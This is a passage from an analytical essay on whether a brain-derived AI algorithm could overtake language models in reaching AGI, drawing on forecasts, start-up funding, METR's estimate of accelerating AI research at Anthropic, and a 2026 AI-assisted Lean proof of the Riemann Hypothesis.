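The result depends almost entirely on which row is used. Alexander expects AGI to use some form of deep learning, since that seems a reasonable way to imitate the brain on a computer. His view rules out the third row. Byrnes expects a very different learning algorithm, so the second or third row would suit his view. The second row gives about a 40 percent chance that the advance comes between 2030 and 2050, which is roughly Byrnes's range, a 20 percent chance that it comes earlier, and a 40 percent chance that it comes later.

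The formula also gives the chance of any large advance, which might not come from the brain or lead to AGI. If only half of such advances would lead to AGI, the 25 percent chance of an advance within three years becomes a 12.5 percent chance of one that would. The formula also treats the present as an ordinary moment in the history of AI, although the field has never had so much money or so many researchers. Alexander thinks that growth in the field roughly cancels the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and that help from AI will make the wait shorter than the formula's estimate.

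He expects M to be short as well. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building up to larger models, and the large computers now exist. Alexander argues that AGI could be near even if it requires a new method, but he doesn't conclude that a challenger will overtake language models. He expects the leading companies to stay with language models as long as these keep improving with scale. If progress stops, he expects them to try the alternatives they already have until one works. A challenger would then get money and processors only after language models had stalled.

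### The companies looking for something else

Investors have not waited for language models to stall. Transformer describes several companies, most of them new, that are working on alternatives:

| Company | Founder | Approach | Raised | Link to the brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models, combined with learning by acting | Over $1 billion | Loosely inspired |
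| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Trial and error without human data | Over $1 billion | Loosely inspired |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models that generate interactive scenes | $1 billion | Slight |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | Theories of the mind, not the brain |

A world model predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to an action. LeCun's version predicts a compressed description of the next moment that leaves out unimportant detail, rather than every pixel. He also has in mind a second system that would act, observe the results and apply what it learned to new situations. In an early demonstration at Meta, where he then worked, a robot using a world model of this kind moved objects it had never seen.

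Silver led much of the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Ineffable Intelligence extends the same idea beyond games. Its systems are meant to learn from experience alone, with no human data to imitate. One rule for learning by trial and error closely matches how the brain's dopamine system works. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described that rule mathematically before anyone knew of the match, so in this case computer science helped to explain the brain.

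None of the four is trying to copy the cortex's learning algorithm, so none is strictly brain-derived. Silver's company comes closest to Byrnes's description because it rejects imitation. Another start-up has not disclosed what it is building.

The world-model companies look more like the challenger Greenblatt expects than the one Byrnes expects. Oliver Cameron, who runs the start-up Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, and they will need far more data to improve. To collect it, companies are paying people to wear head-mounted cameras while they cook and do laundry. None of this suggests that the next method will need only a few processors.

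Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some further innovation, but he puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50 percent. Those ideas could be added to language models, so his estimate is not the chance that a challenger will overtake language models.

Marblestone thinks the brain is still worth studying, but he also thinks deep learning has shown how much scale alone can do. He warns that a system based on neuroscience might be quite dangerous because it would not start from human writing and the ordinary values in it. He thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" by commercializing language models first.

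### The Riemann hypothesis and the limits of imitation

Critics ask Byrnes why nobody has found this better algorithm, given the rewards for doing so. He concedes that profitable technologies seldom arrive in sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier, but he lists a few that did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which has gone unsolved despite years of a million-dollar prize, and he is not sure that billions of dollars would have changed that. The proof might be short and elegant and still take a long time to find.

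The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians use those points to estimate how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

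The proof came much sooner than expected. Kai Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that even one more of the Millennium Prize problems, which include this one, would be solved by the end of the year.

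Byrnes used the Riemann Hypothesis as an example of an undiscovered idea, not as a test that language models would fail, so the proof doesn't refute a prediction. But it weakens the analogy, because a concentrated effort with powerful AI solved the problem within months, and the proof is very long. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it runs to 17 million lines of code and that Alpöge's written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians may still find a simpler proof.

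The proof is harder to reconcile with the claim that existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for language models. Claude could not have imitated this proof, because nobody had it. Training by imitation explains how a model learned number theory, but developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward the attempts that work. In mathematics, such training clearly can take a model beyond what people already know. In 2025, Byrnes expected that it would not take language models to superintelligence.

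Byrnes's broader view could still be right despite the proof, for two reasons. First, mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answer, whereas no such check exists for a business plan. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Second, Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, and Byrnes's test of AGI allows no human help. Human guidance is not always necessary, though. Torres cites a report that most of the mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

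Byrnes last added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, four months before the proof. He added a pointer to his essay on algorithmic progress and did not change the forecast about language models.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

If the first premise is right, the speed of language-model research determines how long a challenger has. The best evidence on that speed comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in computing doesn't explain it.

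METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analyzes the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. This drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to such tests than other companies do, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

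If progress stays twice as fast, R is half as long, so someone who thought language models were six years from AGI should now think they are three years away. If progress keeps accelerating, R is shorter still. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can fully carry out its own improvement, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

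Acceleration is much weaker evidence about how far language models can go. A technology on an S-curve speeds up until its midpoint, so fast progress now is compatible with a limit below AGI. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, which makes a limit that soon less likely. But the tests consist largely of tasks with clear answers, and even Byrnes's supporters should now expect language models to do well on those.

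### What language models still lack

Language models' clearest remaining weakness is learning from experience. A teenager in Florida can learn to drive in about 50 hours, whereas Waymo's driving software, which is not a language model, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read. Developers freeze a model's weights after training, so it doesn't keep learning from its work as a new employee would. Transformer also notes that models have trouble in open-ended situations where it is unclear which action produced a good result. The human brain can learn from less experience, keep learning, and handle such situations on very little power.

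These weaknesses matter for the race only if they keep language models from AGI. Some could just make AGI more expensive. Developers can work around them by giving a model written notes from its earlier work or training it again on new examples, much as chipmakers used extra exposures to get finer patterns from immersion lithography. Byrnes objects that this requires a project for each new kind of job, whereas a person who wants to run a restaurant just learns to do it. The difference might not matter to a customer if other AI systems could carry out those projects cheaply. It would matter where the right data don't exist, or where a mistake during practice is harmful or expensive.

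Language models may form an internal picture of the world, although supporters of world models suspect they don't. Researchers found that a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello had formed a representation of the board. Another transformer, trained on New York driving directions, gave nearly perfect routes, but its internal map contained impossible streets. These experiments suggest that a model can do well on familiar tasks with a faulty picture of the world, and that the faults would cause trouble mainly in unfamiliar tasks.

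### How this contest differs from the earlier ones

In every earlier case, engineers could test a working challenger, such as a steamship or a transistor, and estimate how much it still had to improve. There is no working brain-derived algorithm to measure, so no one can use early performance to estimate its midpoint or ceiling. The base rates for challengers don't apply directly either, because they cover only technologies that reached the market.

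The second difference favors brain-derived AI. Steamships needed coaling stations, but a new algorithm could use the processors, data centers and investors' money already in place for language models. Developers of neural networks for vision and speech had to wait for data and graphics processors, while developers of a brain-derived algorithm might need only the idea. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that a training run with as much computing as a human brain performs in a lifetime, about 3 × 10²³ operations, already cost only about $200,000.

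The algorithm might run inefficiently on current chips, which suit matrix multiplication. This would be a serious obstacle if the algorithm needed a large cluster even at full efficiency, but it would hardly matter if Byrnes is right about how much computing the algorithm needs. At 1 percent efficiency, a job for ten fully used processors would need 1,000, which many companies could rent.

Byrnes expects brain-derived AI largely to skip the niche stage, though he allows that an early version might earn money in robotics. The transformer and AlphaGo had no niche either, but both built on neural networks, which already had paying users. A niche mainly provided money for improvement, and companies such as Ineffable Intelligence have raised a billion dollars without a product. The lack of a brain-derived product is therefore weak evidence that none is coming. But Byrnes's forecast depends on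 much more than skipping the niche stage. The transformer paper's eight authors probably needed only a few person-years to beat recurrent networks at translation, but turning that result into today's language models took many thousands of people.

Language models may also help to invent brain-derived AI, whereas sailing ships carried coal for steamers but had no part in designing steam engines. Byrnes expects language models to help find the new algorithm only in the way that programming tools and search engines do. METR's estimate, if it is roughly right, suggests that this understates their usefulness, and so does the Riemann proof. But language models would also speed up work on language models, where the companies with the best models now put most of their effort.

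If a language model discovered the brain-derived algorithm with little human help, it would be hard to say which technology had reached AGI first, because a system that can make such a discovery may already be close to AGI. Byrnes replies that he isn't sure he cares, because his concern is what the new kind of AI would do once it existed. Still, the head-start argument would have been nearly right in this scenario.

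### Where the challenger's chances come from

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the ceiling. Let p be the chance that language models can reach AGI at all, and q the chance that a challenger gets there sooner even though they can. If someone eventually finds a challenger that works,

chance that the challenger is first = (1 − p) + p × q

Suppose language models, if they can reach AGI, will do so in five years, and a new method needs two years to mature. Someone would have to discover the method within three years for it to mature in time. The chance of an advance as large as deep learning in that time is 3/19, or 16 percent, by Alexander's formula. The second column uses that figure for q. The third column is for the case where language models need only three years, which leaves one year for the discovery and a chance of 1/17, or 6 percent.

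| Chance that language models can reach AGI | Challenger first, if they need five years | Challenger first, if they need three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 24% | 15% |
| 50% | 58% | 53% |
| 10% | 92% | 91% |

These figures overstate the chances of a brain-derived algorithm, because they count any new method of that size and assume that it would lead to AGI. They also show why the two sides react so differently to news of faster progress. Cutting the remaining time from five years to three lowers the challenger's chances by more than a third in the estimate of someone who is 90 percent sure that language models can reach AGI, but changes almost nothing for someone as doubtful as Byrnes.
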